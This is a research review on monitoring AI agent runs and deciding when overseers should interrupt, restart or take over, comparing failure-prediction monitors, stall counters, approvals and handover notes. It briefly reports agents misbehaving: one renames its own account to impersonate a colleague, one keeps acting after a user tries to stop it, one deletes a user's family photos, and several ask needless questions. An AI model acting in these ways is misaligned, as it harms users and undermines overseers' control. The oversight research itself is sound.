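People seem to wait longer than models do. Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistants Overassist*, had teachers watch a student solve a problem. The student was a small language model, and its reasoning appeared 50 characters at a time. At each point the teacher could wait or send one message. For 30 brain teasers, the researchers compared four language models with 25 people:

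| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Problems on which the teacher stepped in | 74% | 94% |
| Average point of stepping in | 74% of the way through | 24% of the way through |
| Stepped in when the student would have been right | 37% | 72% |
| Revealed the full solution, as a share of messages | 5.4% | 14.2% |

When the models could read the finished reasoning and knew whether the answer was right, they never interrupted a student who would have solved the brain teaser. Their early interruptions therefore came largely from not knowing how the attempt would end, which an overseer doesn't know during a live run either.

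The study shows that current models tend to interrupt early when left to choose, but not that a human's timing would rescue more agent runs. A teacher has a reason to let a student struggle, and a wrong guess at a riddle does no damage. But if an agent is about to delete a database, someone needs to stop it first, however promising the rest of its reasoning is.

*The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (Modgil, 2026) used only one agent run, but a real one, in which a Claude agent repaired a bug in an astronomy library. Three annotators read the run's 56 actions and, following the same written rules, marked each point where the agent should pause, reflect or clarify something. They flagged eight, six and fifteen actions. No action was flagged by all three, and only six were flagged by two. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect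 agreement, was 0.047.

One run and three annotators are too few to show how often people disagree in general. The measure also counts two people as disagreeing if they flag neighbouring steps for the same reason. The agent eventually fixed the bug by itself, so there may have been no right moment to interrupt. The annotators who reviewed Sentry's decisions agreed much more closely, but they judged short extracts and didn't have to search a whole run for the right moment. People may agree fairly well on whether an agent is in trouble at a given point and still disagree about when to step in. A monitor trained on one person's chosen moments could therefore learn that person's habits.

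### Stall counters, approvals and questions

A stall counter is a simple way to decide when a run needs outside help. After each step, the harness or a coordinating agent judges whether the run has made progress. If it hasn't, the harness or agent adds one to a count, and acts when the count reaches a limit. A progress ledger records the information used to judge progress, such as what the agents have finished and whether they are repeating themselves. In the renamed-account run, a limit of three waiting turns would have prevented the other 78 waiting turns.

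The action taken at the limit matters as much as the count. Magentic-One's coordinating agent keeps such a ledger and responds to a stall by making a new plan, but the new plan can rest on the same false belief as the old one. Handing the run to a person, or to a model with a fresh context, is more likely to remove that belief.

The count also has to fall when the agent makes progress. Modgil tested a monitor that scored an agent's apparent frustration and raised alarms when the score passed a threshold. Across five runs, its three alarms each fired on between 39% and 83% of actions. Modgil first attributed this to the agents never recovering, but later withdrew that explanation in an erratum, because none of the monitor's rules could lower the score and its built-in decay had never run. The agreement results above don't depend on the monitor.

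An approval point stops the agent before a particular kind of action, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Coding agents usually ask for approval by category of tool, so a harmless command can need the same confirmation as a destructive one. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026; unrelated to Sentry) cites long-standing research showing that people who face too many confirmations stop paying attention to them. It proposes deciding in context whether to carry out each action, ask a person or refuse. Approval makes most sense for actions that a rollback can't undo.

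A person can also approve a bad action because they can't see its consequences. *From Control to Foresight* (He and Lim, 2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes a cheap flight with a one-hour connection. It suggests showing the user simulated outcomes before they decide, such as a 30% risk of delay on this flight and a safer one for $50 more. The paper contains no experiment. The simulation also depends on the quality of the model behind it, so an agent with a false belief about the flight could produce a reassuring but wrong forecast.

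Agents can ask for help themselves, which suits ambiguous goals better than an outside alarm does, but it is hard to get them to ask only when they need to. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) gave small models requests such as "ship the draft addressed to Sam" when there was only one such draft. Four of the five models asked a needless question more than 80% of the time, and adding an instruction to the prompt increased the burden on a simulated overseer. The researchers had chosen models that over-asked, so the rate is weak evidence about agents in general.

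Needless questions matter more when one person supervises several agents at once, as some Codex users now do. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* treats the person's attention as a limited resource. An agent should weigh whether to look for the answer on its own, continue with work that doesn't depend on it, or add its question to the person's queue. In the checkout example, the agent could write the rest of the code while it waits for an answer about discounts.

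People can't always interrupt an agent. Of the 30 products that *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined, five gave users no easy way to steer the agent between sending a request and getting the result. Another six were enterprise platforms whose agents often run without human involvement once a business has set them up. When users can interrupt, they may do so for a simple reason. In another SWE-chat session, a user asked for a change to a README file and the agent started running installation commands. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word.

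### What a person needs to take over

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes several ways a handover can fail. The user may not be able to tell what the agent has done or plans to do next. The user may regain control only after the consequential action, or the agent may continue after the user tries to stop it. In one case, Claude Cowork was tidying a user's desktop, and the user couldn't see which files it was removing until a folder of about 15 years of family photos had disappeared.

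A handover should therefore begin by stopping the agent and anything it has started. The person then needs the goal, the actions already taken, the beliefs nobody has checked, and the effects that can't be undone. For the renamed-account run, the handover note could be this short:

| What the person needs | Contents of the note |
|---|---|
| Goal | Get the repository's address from Alex Turner, clone the repository and start a server |
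| Actions taken | Renamed the agent's own account "Alex Turner"; tried two guessed addresses and two web searches; sent one message |
| Unchecked belief | Alex Turner has received the question |
| Effects that remain | Two Alex Turners in the directory, which an administrator can fix; a message to Mike Chen, which nobody can unsend |

The list of actions should come from the harness's log. If the agent had written the note alone, it would probably have reported that it was waiting for Alex, as it had 81 times before. Its account is still useful for the third row because it shows what the agent believed, but the note should mark each belief as unchecked unless a tool result supports it.

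With this note, a person could restore the account name and write to the real Alex within a minute or two. If the person returns the work to the agent, the agent also needs a note, because its context still describes the directory as it was before the correction and contains the belief that Alex has the question.

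## Can an overseer tell in time that a run will fail?

Rollback, restart and takeover all depend on an alarm that comes early enough for them to help. Researchers have built many monitors to raise this alarm, but the monitors predict different things. Some estimate whether the whole run will fail, some whether the latest step is wrong, and some whether an error will go unrepaired.

These predictions can differ at the same moment. When the agent in the renamed-account run changed its username, the step was wrong, but the run could still have succeeded. Whether the agent would repair the error depended on steps it had not yet taken.

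An overseer who confuses these predictions will intervene at the wrong times. Most successful runs in *Failure as a Process* contained an error that the agent recovered from, so stopping every run at its first error would have ended them. A prediction that a run will fail can be right before the agent has made any mistake, because the task is too hard for it. ReCoF predicts only whether a known error will last.

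### How to judge an alarm

The usual score for a monitor is AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen failed run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC measures how well the monitor ranks runs, but an overseer also has to choose a threshold at which to act.

The threshold matters because a monitor checks each run many times, and a single false alarm stops the run. If every check had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 30 checks would stop $1 - 0.99^{30}$, or 26%, of the runs that would have succeeded. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets the threshold using whole runs. It records the highest score in each of a set of successful runs that the monitor did not train on, then chooses a threshold that no more than 10% of these highest scores exceed.

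Researchers comparing monitors at the same false-positive rate need to measure how early the alarms come as well as recall. With the 10% false-positive target, a simple anomaly detector in the PrefixGuard tests caught every failed run on three of the four benchmarks, but on average only 4% to 8% of the run was left when it raised the alarm.

### What the agent reports about itself

An agent's own confidence is an easy signal to collect. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open models answer research questions by searching the web, with eight attempts per question. The models gave a confidence score from 0 to 100 with every tool call. The researchers also computed measures from the models' token probabilities, such as how improbable the text of each step was. They cut the runs off at different points and tested how well each signal predicted the outcome.

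At the end of a run, stated confidence predicted the outcome well, with an average AUROC of 0.85, better than the token-probability measures. At the halfway point, no signal averaged more than 0.60, and combining the signals didn't help.

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to agents changing direction. On BrowseComp, a set of questions with hard-to-find answers, 87% of runs contained at least one detectable change, and the average was 8.5. In one run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its stated confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches, and it then opened the page of the right man, Francis L. Bartels. An overseer who took the drop as a warning would have stopped the run just before it succeeded. Confidence became much more informative after the last change of direction, but an overseer can't know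 which change is the last until the run ends.

The main prompt asked how likely the current step was to find useful information, not whether the run would succeed. Two other versions, tested on one model, asked about the final answer and showed the same late rise in AUROC.

Confidence was more useful for predicting failure in coding tasks. On Terminal-Bench, its AUROC at the halfway point was between 0.66 and 0.78 for three models. Commands in a terminal leave lasting changes, so a bad start is harder to abandon than in a search task, and only half of the runs changed direction.

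In a smaller test, an outside model, GLM-5.1, read GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs and rated the risk of failure from patterns such as repeated unsuccessful searches:

| Share of run completed | AUROC, outside monitor | AUROC, stated confidence | Monitor's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.622 | 0.555 | 0.067 |
| 30% | 0.663 | 0.584 | 0.079 |
| 50% | 0.680 | 0.560 | 0.120 |
| 70% | 0.727 | 0.584 | 0.143 |
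| 90% | 0.767 | 0.701 | 0.066 |
| 100% | 0.806 | 0.933 | −0.127 |

The outside monitor predicted failure better than the agent's own confidence did until the agent finished, but worse after that. This result comes from one pair of models on one benchmark, and the cut-off points may make the monitor look more accurate than it would be on a live run, where an overseer doesn't know when the run is half over. If failed runs are longer, as they often are, their halfway point comes later, which leaves more time for unsuccessful searches to accumulate.

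Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, found such a leak in another monitor. The monitor scored 0.630 after the first quarter of each run, but 0.566 after a fixed number of turns that covered about as much of the work.

For search tasks, Li and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish before deciding whether to restart it. They compared an agent that paused to replan whenever its confidence fell below 80% with one that finished its run and started again if its final confidence was below 90%. The new run began with a note that the earlier answer was probably wrong. Restarting after the finish gave higher accuracy for a similar number of steps, with both models and on all three benchmarks. Waiting is acceptable in these tasks because searching and reading pages changes nothing. An agent that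 can delete files or send payments may do damage before it reports low confidence.

### Monitors that read the record

*StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to monitor software repairs. The monitor reads the step number and the last three actions with their results. Its training data came from 4,867 tasks, and every excerpt from a run that eventually failed was labeled "abort". The monitor checks a run at step 5 and every third step after that. Its risk score is the probability it gives to the answer "abort", so it doesn't need to write out its reasoning, and each check costs about $0.0002.

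The researchers aimed to stop no more than 5% of successful runs. They tested the monitor on SWE-bench Verified and on part of SWE-bench Pro, another set of software tasks:

| Agent and benchmark | AUROC | Successful runs stopped | Failing runs caught | Change in cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Verified | 0.622 | 1.0% | 5.0% | −4.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Verified | 0.561 | 0.0% | 0.0% | +0.2% |
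| GPT-5.6 Luna, Pro | 0.614 | 27.8% | 43.5% | −24.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Pro | 0.579 | 8.4% | 19.8% | −30.6% |

This AUROC compares runs at points where they had cost similar amounts. A baseline that used only the step number scored between 0.47 and 0.53, about chance, so the text of the run carried some information beyond the step number.

For GPT-5.6 Luna, AUROC was almost the same on both benchmarks, but the false-positive rate rose from 1.0% to 27.8% on Pro. Successful runs were longer on Pro, which gave the monitor more chances to raise a false alarm, and the monitor's scores may also have shifted. Total spending on Pro fell by about 45%, and the number of solved tasks fell by 28%. Each solved task therefore cost less, but the drop in solved tasks makes this a poor trade for someone who needs them done.

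Liang and colleagues show that stopping runs lowers the cost per solved task only if

$$g > m + r$$

Here $g$ is the share of the agents' running cost that stopping avoids, $m$ is the monitoring cost as a share of that running cost, and $r$ is the share of successful runs that the monitor stops. Claude Opus 5, judging Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs on Verified, had the study's highest AUROC, 0.747. Stopping avoided 16.0% of the running cost, but monitoring added 44.9%, so each solved task cost 34.7% more.

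PrefixGuard updates its estimate of the risk of failure after every step of a run. It turns each step into a structured record of the action and its result, sorts these records into 16 or 32 learned types of event, and feeds the sequence to a small recurrent network, which estimates the risk. Huang and colleagues trained separate versions to predict failure within a set number of further steps, or at any later point. The table gives results with the threshold set for a 10% false-positive rate, though the actual rates ranged from 7% to 12%.

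| Benchmark | Caught, failure within 3 steps | Run left at alarm | Caught, failure at any point | Run left at alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (web tasks) | 51% | 4% | 66% | 40% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 99.7% | 17% | 88% | 55% |
| SkillsBench (varied tasks) | 74% | 6% | 70% | 56% |
| Terminal-Bench | 96% | 22% | 88% | 62% |

The share of the run left is averaged over all failed runs, counting those the monitor missed as zero. Every task in the test set also appeared in the training set. On Terminal-Bench, 34,397 runs covered only 89 tasks, so the monitor could learn which tasks agents usually fail. Catching 88% of failures with an average of more than half the run left would be very useful if the result held for new tasks and agents, but Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured this.

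Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, tested their monitor on tasks it had not trained on. They labelled the steps of a failed run as failing only from a key step onward, which they defined as the first critical error that the agent never corrected and that was associated with the failure. They questioned labelling every step as failing because a failed run may start well. Gemini 3.5 Flash chose the key steps, and in a sample, 80% of its choices were within one step of people's choices.

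The monitor counts repetitions, loops and errors. It also asks the agent for its next move ten times at the same point and measures how much the answers differ. In one run, the agent had to set a due date in January 2030 but clicked "Previous Month" twice. The count-based score peaked at the second click. Two steps later, the ten answers named seven different things to click, and the consistency-based score jumped to 0.96. The run continued to its limit of 30 steps.

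At a risk threshold of 0.5, monitors trained on final outcomes stopped 87% to 93% of successful runs, compared with about 28% for those trained on key steps. Some of that gap is probably a matter of scale, because key-step labels mark fewer steps as failing and so lower all the scores. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is more informative:

| False-positive rate | Failures caught, WebArena-Lite | Failures caught, Online-Mind2Web |
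|---|---|---|
| At most 5% | 24.2% | 22.6% |
| At most 10% | 32.3% | 31.2% |
| At most 20% | 44.3% | 44.5% |

These are the best results from several versions of the monitor, and an alarm counted only if it came at or after the key step. That stricter rule and the use of new tasks may each explain part of the gap between these results and PrefixGuard's.

Monitors that read an agent's reasoning work only if the agent writes it down. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their consistency score needs either this written reasoning or summaries of the agent's decisions.

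*AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor built to find the decisive error as it happens. The paper defines the decisive error as the earliest step at which a correction could have led to success. Taken literally, that would often be the first step, since an agent that sometimes solves a task could still succeed from there. The model judges that labelled the data therefore also had to find a substantive error.

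The dataset has about 2,300 runs by multi-agent systems in coding, maths and other agent tasks. Some of the failures occurred naturally, and the researchers created others by inserting an error into a successful run and letting the system continue. Training starts with pairs of prefixes from the same run. One ends just before the decisive error, where the right answer is "continue", and the other ends just after it, where the right answer is "alarm".

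The resulting 7-billion-parameter model scored up to 19.9% higher at identifying errors exactly than leading proprietary models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and its predictions were on average about a third as far from the true step as theirs. But Zhang and colleagues filtered the successful runs strictly, removing any with an invalid tool call. Ordinary successful runs often contain errors that the agent later repairs, so the monitor may raise more false alarms in practice.

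### Hard tasks or failing runs?

A monitor can score well by recognising hard tasks, even if it can't tell a failing run from a successful one on the same task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues illustrate this with two software repairs that an agent attempted ten times each. It solved one nine times and the other once. Suppose a predictor ignores the runs and gives every attempt its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9. Of the 100 possible pairs of a failed run and a successful one, it ranks 81 correctly and one wrongly, and ties the other 18. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.90. Within either task, every run has the same score, so the AUROC is 0.50.

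In general, the AUROC over a mixed set of tasks is a weighted average:

$$A_{\text{pool}} = w A_{\text{within}} + (1 - w) A_{\text{cross}}$$

$A_{\text{within}}$ compares pairs of runs by the same model on the same task, $A_{\text{cross}}$ covers all other pairs, and $w$ is the share of pairs in the first group. With thousands of runs, $w$ is tiny. It was below 0.07% in the datasets that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, so the usual AUROC barely measures whether a monitor can pick out the failing run.

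Their largest dataset contains 80,036 software repairs by three Llama 3 models:

| What the predictor had | AUROC, all runs | AUROC, same model and task |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| First 5 turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| First 10 turns | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| First 20 turns | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Only the failure rate of that model and task | 0.95 | 0.50 |

For a stronger agent, Qwen3-Coder-480B, the same-task score stayed at about 0.50 through the first 20 turns. EarlyEval, a monitor from other researchers, scored 0.72 on that agent's runs before the agent took its first step, so that score could only have come from information about the task.

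The agent's internal activations predicted failure no better. Probes trained on them averaged an AUROC of about 0.51 within the same task for two open models. The length of the run so far predicted failure better than the probes did when tasks were mixed, but it also scored about 0.50 within a task. The tests could have missed a small effect, but for one of the models they ruled out a same-task AUROC above about 0.55.

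The signal was also weaker for better agents. Among 17 models, the same-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. The models differed in other ways too, but the trend is discouraging for monitoring current agents.

The problem probably affects PrefixGuard. On what appears to be the same collection of 10,832 τ²-Bench runs, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues scored each run by how often the same agent failed its other attempts at the same task. That score alone gave an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.90 in the groups with enough data. The StopLoss evaluation can't settle the question, because each agent attempted each task only once.

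How much the objection matters depends on the overseer's goal. An overseer who wants to save money may only need to know that a task is hard. In one simulation with a budget of two million tokens, a policy that favoured tasks another model had often solved completed 162 tasks, compared with 53 when tasks were taken in turn. However, the policy also knew in advance how many tokens each task would use on average. Before restarting a run, the overseer needs to know that it is doing worse than a fresh attempt would. Knowing that the task is hard isn't enough, because the new run would face the same task.

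Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also estimated how good a monitor would have to be, by simulating runs that were stopped after five turns so that the saved tokens could be used for other attempts. This solved more tasks only when the monitor's same-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with a budget of ten million tokens, or 0.93 with five million. The early monitors they tested scored between 0.50 and 0.55. The required accuracy depends on the benchmark and might be lower for a later alarm or for a restart that keeps some of the old work.

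### Training on pairs from the same task

One answer is to train a monitor on pairs of runs at the same task, one failed and one successful. Both runs face the same difficulty, so the monitor can tell them apart only by how the runs themselves differ. FailFast uses such pairs, but the rest of its training still rewards it for recognising hard tasks. Its cold restarts did almost no better than the stopped runs would have done, as one would expect if many of its alarms mark hard tasks.

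Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained a predictor only on comparisons between runs of the same task. Its AUROC on the Llama runs was 0.526 after one turn, 0.535 after three and 0.547 after five, only a modest improvement. Training on same-task comparisons stops a monitor from getting credit for recognising hard tasks, but it can't add evidence that the run hasn't produced yet. FailFast's rule of waiting 20 steps fits this result, since the same-task signal grew stronger later in these runs.

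### Limiting false alarms by betting

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, bound the rates of false alarms and missed failures mathematically. Their monitor is a set of readable rules, such as "the agent repeated an action and the tool call failed". At each step, $X_t$ is 1 if any rule applies and 0 if none does. The monitor starts with a stake of $E_0 = 1$ and bets on the rules applying more often than a reference rate $p$:

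$$E_t = E_{t-1} \times \frac{e^{\lambda X_t}}{1 - p + p\,e^{\lambda}}$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the size of the bet. The stake grows when a rule applies and shrinks when none does. The monitor stops the run once the stake reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 100 when $\alpha = 0.01$. If the rules apply at a rate of $p$ or less, the bet is fair or unfavourable, so the chance that the stake ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$.

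For a fixed set of rules, this gives two bounds:

$$P(\text{false alarm}) \le \alpha + \epsilon_0$$

$$P(\text{no alarm by step } t \mid \text{failing run}) \le \epsilon_1 + e^{-tD}$$

$\epsilon_0$ is the share of successful runs in which the rules may apply too often, and $\epsilon_1$ is the share of failing runs in which they may apply too rarely. $D$ grows with the gap between how often the rules apply in the other failing runs and how often they must apply to trigger an alarm. The second bound is useful only if that gap is positive.

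When the monitor learns its rules from data, the guarantees depend on two further assumptions. First, the next successful run must come from the same distribution as earlier successful runs, and the next failing run from the same distribution as earlier failing runs. A new model or a new kind of task could break this assumption. Second, the learning method must be stable, so that replacing some training runs with similar ones doesn't greatly change how often the rules apply.

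Chen and colleagues tested the method on software repairs by Ministral 3 8B, with 180 runs for learning and 120 for testing. They set $\epsilon_0$ to 0.1 and $\epsilon_1$ to 0.6, accepting that the monitor might miss most failures. In the test, the monitor stopped 29 of 98 failing runs and 3 of 22 successful ones, and cut token use by 34%. With so few successful runs, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 35%.

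The guarantee is also weaker because the training set contained only 34 successful runs. Even with perfect stability, the simplified bound in *Learn then Bet* allows about a 34% chance, at 95% confidence, that the rules apply too often in the next successful run. With 1,000 successful runs, the figure would be about 14%.

Protecting against false alarms also delays detection. At this test's settings, the stake rises by about 6.5% on each step where a rule applies and falls by 23% on each step where none does. Even if a rule applies on every step, the stake takes at least 73 steps to reach 100. Many of the runs in the other studies ended sooner than that.

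## When is a fresh start worth more than continuing?

Before restarting a run, an overseer has to compare the chance that it succeeds with the chance that a new run succeeds on the remaining budget. A run that will probably fail may still have a better chance than its replacement, so even an early alarm is not enough reason to restart. When the alarm comes late, there can be too little budget left for another attempt.

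### Prefix value and restart value

Shen and colleagues define both chances. Suppose an agent works on a task $x$ with a budget of $B$ steps, and $h_t$ is the prefix up to step $t$. The prefix value is the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from there:

$$V(h_t) = P(\text{success} \mid h_t,\ B-t \text{ steps left})$$

The restart value is the probability that a fresh run succeeds within $b$ steps:

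$$R(x, b) = P(\text{a fresh run of } x \text{ succeeds within } b \text{ steps})$$

A restart at step $t$ leaves $B-t$ steps for the new run, so the overseer should restart when

$$R(x, B-t) - V(h_t) \ge \mu$$

The margin $\mu$ allows for errors in the estimates and for the cost of restarting. Shen and colleagues set it at 0.10.

Take an invented task with a budget of 100 steps. Five of eight earlier runs succeeded, after 40, 50, 55, 60 and 90 steps, and the other three used all 100 steps and failed. The current run has a prefix value of 0.25, which for simplicity stays the same throughout. The restart value is the share of the eight earlier runs that succeeded within the number of steps left:

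| Step reached | Steps left | Restart value | Prefix value | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70 | 0.50 | 0.25 | Restart |
| 45 | 55 | 0.375 | 0.25 | Restart |
| 50 | 50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Equal |
| 55 | 45 | 0.125 | 0.25 | Continue |

A restart at step 30 leaves enough time to match the earlier runs that succeeded in 40, 50, 55 and 60 steps, but by step 55 there is only enough time to match the 40-step run. Restarting is therefore worth less at step 55, even though the current run is no better than it was at step 30.

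If the new run gets its own budget of 100 steps, the restart value is 0.625 at any point, so restarting is then better at step 55 too. But the task may take 155 steps in all. The overseer should also consider what the current run could do with the same extra steps, since its prefix value is based on having only 45 left.

The current run in this example is unusually weak. None of the eight earlier runs had finished by step 30, so an average run at that point has a 0.625 chance of succeeding if it continues and a 0.50 chance if it restarts. By the end of step 55, three of the eight had succeeded, and two of the other five succeeded later. An average run that is still going then has a 0.40 chance if it continues and a 0.125 chance if it restarts. On this task, an overseer who can't tell whether a run is better or worse than average should let it continue.

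### Restarting without good information

Current monitors often can't show whether a restart is worthwhile, because early in a run they barely beat chance at separating failing from successful attempts at the same task. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates restarting runs anyway, using 147,002 recorded runs by coding agents. The simulated harness stops a run after 20,000 tokens and replaces it with another recorded run on the same problem. The replacement counts as a success only if it solved the problem within the tokens left from a limit shared by both runs. If that limit is 75,000 tokens, the replacement has 55,000.

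The table shows the results at that limit when the harness restarts every run that a simple monitor scores below the median:

| Agent and model | Solved by continuing | Solved with restarts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder | 46.2% | 41.5% |
| SWE-agent, Qwen3.5 | 28.7% | 20.7% |
| OpenHands, Qwen3.5 | 27.2% | 20.2% |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.1% | 35.8% |

Srinivasan and colleagues tried 224 combinations of agent, token limit and stopping threshold. In 216 of them, continuing solved more problems and used fewer tokens on average.

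With the two Qwen3.5 agents, the monitor did better than restarting the same number of runs at random, by 0.8 and 2.0 percentage points. Nearly all of this gain came from restarting more runs on hard problems, where fewer runs would have succeeded if left alone. Choosing between runs on the same problem added at most 0.24 points. Beating random restarts is therefore a poor test of a monitor, because never restarting can do better than both.

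These results apply to cold restarts with a weak monitor. The simulation also omits the rising cost of later steps, so it may understate the cost of letting a long run continue.

### How the same alarm can help or harm

Better predictions would not remove the need to know the restart value. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, give an example in which half of all runs would fail. A monitor catches 90% of the failing runs and stops 10% of the successful ones, so it correctly stops 45% of all runs and wrongly stops 5%. If each restarted run succeeds with probability $R$, the change in the success rate is

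$$0.45R - 0.05(1-R) = 0.5R - 0.05$$

The monitor is 90% accurate in every case, but the effect of restarting depends on $R$, the chance that a fresh run succeeds in the remaining time. Restarting lowers the success rate by 5 percentage points if $R$ is zero, makes no difference if $R$ is 10%, and raises it by 35 points if $R$ is 80%. When $R$ is zero, even a perfect monitor can't add successes, although it can save money by ending hopeless runs.

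An agent's record may not be enough to show whether it should continue or restart. For example, an agent might have no success after 20 steps on each of two tasks, with one step left on each. If every run of the first task succeeds at step 21, the agent should continue. If runs of the second task succeed at the first step or never, only a restart could succeed. The record is the same in both cases, so the overseer also needs to know how long successful runs of each task usually take.

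Jain and Vedam found that the effect of restarting differed between two models on the same seven software problems. With a total limit of 30 model calls, restarting GPT-5.6 Luna after 16 calls raised its success rate by an estimated 2.3 points. The same rule lowered DeepSeek V4 Flash's success rate by 42.3 points, because many of its solutions came after call 16 and a second attempt had only 14 calls. Luna's gain depended on a single failed run, and across all 19 problems Luna was given, the estimated effect was slightly negative.

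They then tested whether their data could show that restarting or continuing was better for a particular problem at a particular moment. They had five runs for each combination of model and problem. Their test allowed a 5% chance of even one wrong verdict across all the comparisons, and it reached no verdict in any of the 103 cases where a run was still going. Although the test is strict, it reflects a real difficulty. By its standard, an overseer would need to see 90 failures in a row to establish that the chance of success is below 10%.

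### Accurate predictions and harmful interventions

The critic built by Vasudev and colleagues was also accurate in testing but unhelpful in live runs, where its warnings made agents worse at HotPotQA. Its test set covered only 21 tasks, and every step was labelled with the run's final outcome, so the critic may have scored well partly by recognising hard tasks.

In another version of the experiment, the harness undid the agent's latest action and let it try again. MiniMax-M2.1's success on HotPotQA still fell from 64.0% to about 38%, nearly as low as with the warnings.

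Almost all the harm came from interventions at the first two steps, in runs where the agent would otherwise have succeeded immediately. A rollback often led the agent to abandon a correct answer and start searching, which triggered more interventions. With Qwen3-8B, a rule that only allowed rollbacks after step 5 achieved 53.0%, compared with 51.0% for the critic at its usual threshold and 57.0% for no intervention. This suggests that a simple delay can work as well as a trained predictor. Vasudev and colleagues recommend never intervening in the first two steps.

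They also estimated the most that better prediction could achieve. In the table, a perfect critic triggers rollbacks only in runs that would fail. The last column instead lets the agent finish two runs and assumes that the overseer always picks the better one:

| Agent on HotPotQA | No intervention | Perfectly targeted rollbacks | Best of two finished runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.0% | 64.7% | 68.0% |
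| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 75.0% | 77.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 68.0% | 75.0% |

Perfect prediction would add only 4 to 8 points because the agent still has to benefit from the intervention. Finishing both runs avoids interrupting a run that would have succeeded, but it requires a full second run and a reliable way to choose between the answers. This approach suits question answering better than tasks in which an unfinished run could do damage.

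### Measuring the prefix value by replay

Shen and colleagues measured the prefix value directly by putting an agent back into the middle of its own failed runs and letting it continue many times. Their main agent used Qwen3.6-27B to repair software, with a budget of 100 steps. It attempted each of 150 SWE-bench Verified problems eight times, solving 77 every time and 28 never. The study used failed runs from the 21 problems that the agent solved between two and six times, where success was possible but uncertain.

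For each run, the researchers started a clean copy of the software environment and reran the recorded commands in order. After every step, they compared the output and the changed files with the original record. If anything differed beyond harmless details such as timestamps, they discarded the run. About three-quarters of the runs replayed exactly.

They saved the environment every five steps up to step 50, and every ten steps after that. From a saved point, they gave the agent the recorded conversation up to that step and let it continue for the remaining steps. The agent's random choices could differ from those in the original run, so some continuations succeeded where the original had failed. The share of continuations that passed the benchmark's tests is an estimate of $V$ at that point.

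The researchers began with eight continuations from each saved point. Where the success rate fell sharply between two points, they tested steps in between to locate the drop more precisely, then ran up to 32 continuations on either side of the largest drop. This produced curves for 47 failed runs from 15,576 continuations, or about 331 per run.

Of the 47 failed runs, 17 collapsed suddenly, meaning that one drop accounted for at least half of the run's total loss, and 30 declined gradually. The decisive step, where the largest drop occurred, came 28% of the way through the median run. In 35 runs, it came at or before the agent's first edit to the code.

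One sudden collapse occurred while the agent was fixing a spacing bug in Matplotlib, a plotting library. At step 5 it read the relevant class, and 9 of 32 continuations from that point succeeded. At step 6 it decided that the fix belonged in a different class and searched for that one. None of the 32 continuations from there succeeded. The search itself was harmless, but the agent had adopted a wrong diagnosis, which roughly fits the wrong-belief account of lock-in.

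In one run on SymPy, a mathematics library, the agent pursued a wrong theory, and its chance of success fell gradually from 6 in 8 at step 5 to almost nothing over about 20 steps. For much of that time, it could still have abandoned the theory. A wrong belief can persist for many steps before it makes failure nearly certain.

The point of no return is the earliest step from which $V$ stays below 0.15, with 95% confidence at each point tested. In practice, this takes 24 continuations with no successes. The point of no return came a median of six steps after the decisive step (two in sudden collapses and 13 in gradual declines). Reaching it is a good reason to stop spending money on a run, but not always a reason to restart. In one Django repair, it came at step 93, too late for a new run to finish within the budget.

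Some of the late decline comes from the shrinking step budget rather than the agent's mistakes. About 31% of continuations ran out of steps. In ten of the runs, the researchers gave continuations a full 100 steps, and the decisive step moved later in four.

### Where judges place the mistake

The replay curves can also be used to test language models that read a finished run and mark its first mistake. Four OpenAI models each applied Traverse's definition to the 47 runs, giving 188 answers. The models named a step in 162 of these answers, but only seven of those steps were the decisive one, and another 43 came after the point of no return. At about two-thirds of the named steps, the agent's chance of success did not fall.

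In the Matplotlib run, three judges marked step 17, where the agent first stated its wrong diagnosis in full, and one marked step 49, but the agent had already lost its chance at step 6. Judges tend to mark the step where a mistake becomes visible, which can be well after the agent has committed to it.

The two newest judges, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, also found a mistake in eight of ten successful runs. A human annotator who saw only the task and the steps marked a mistake in one of the ten, and Claude Opus 5.5, given the same information, marked none. But on failed runs, their labels were not much better than the judges' at finding where the chance of success fell. It did not fall at five of the ten human-labelled steps that the researchers tested, or at nine of the 12 labelled by Claude.

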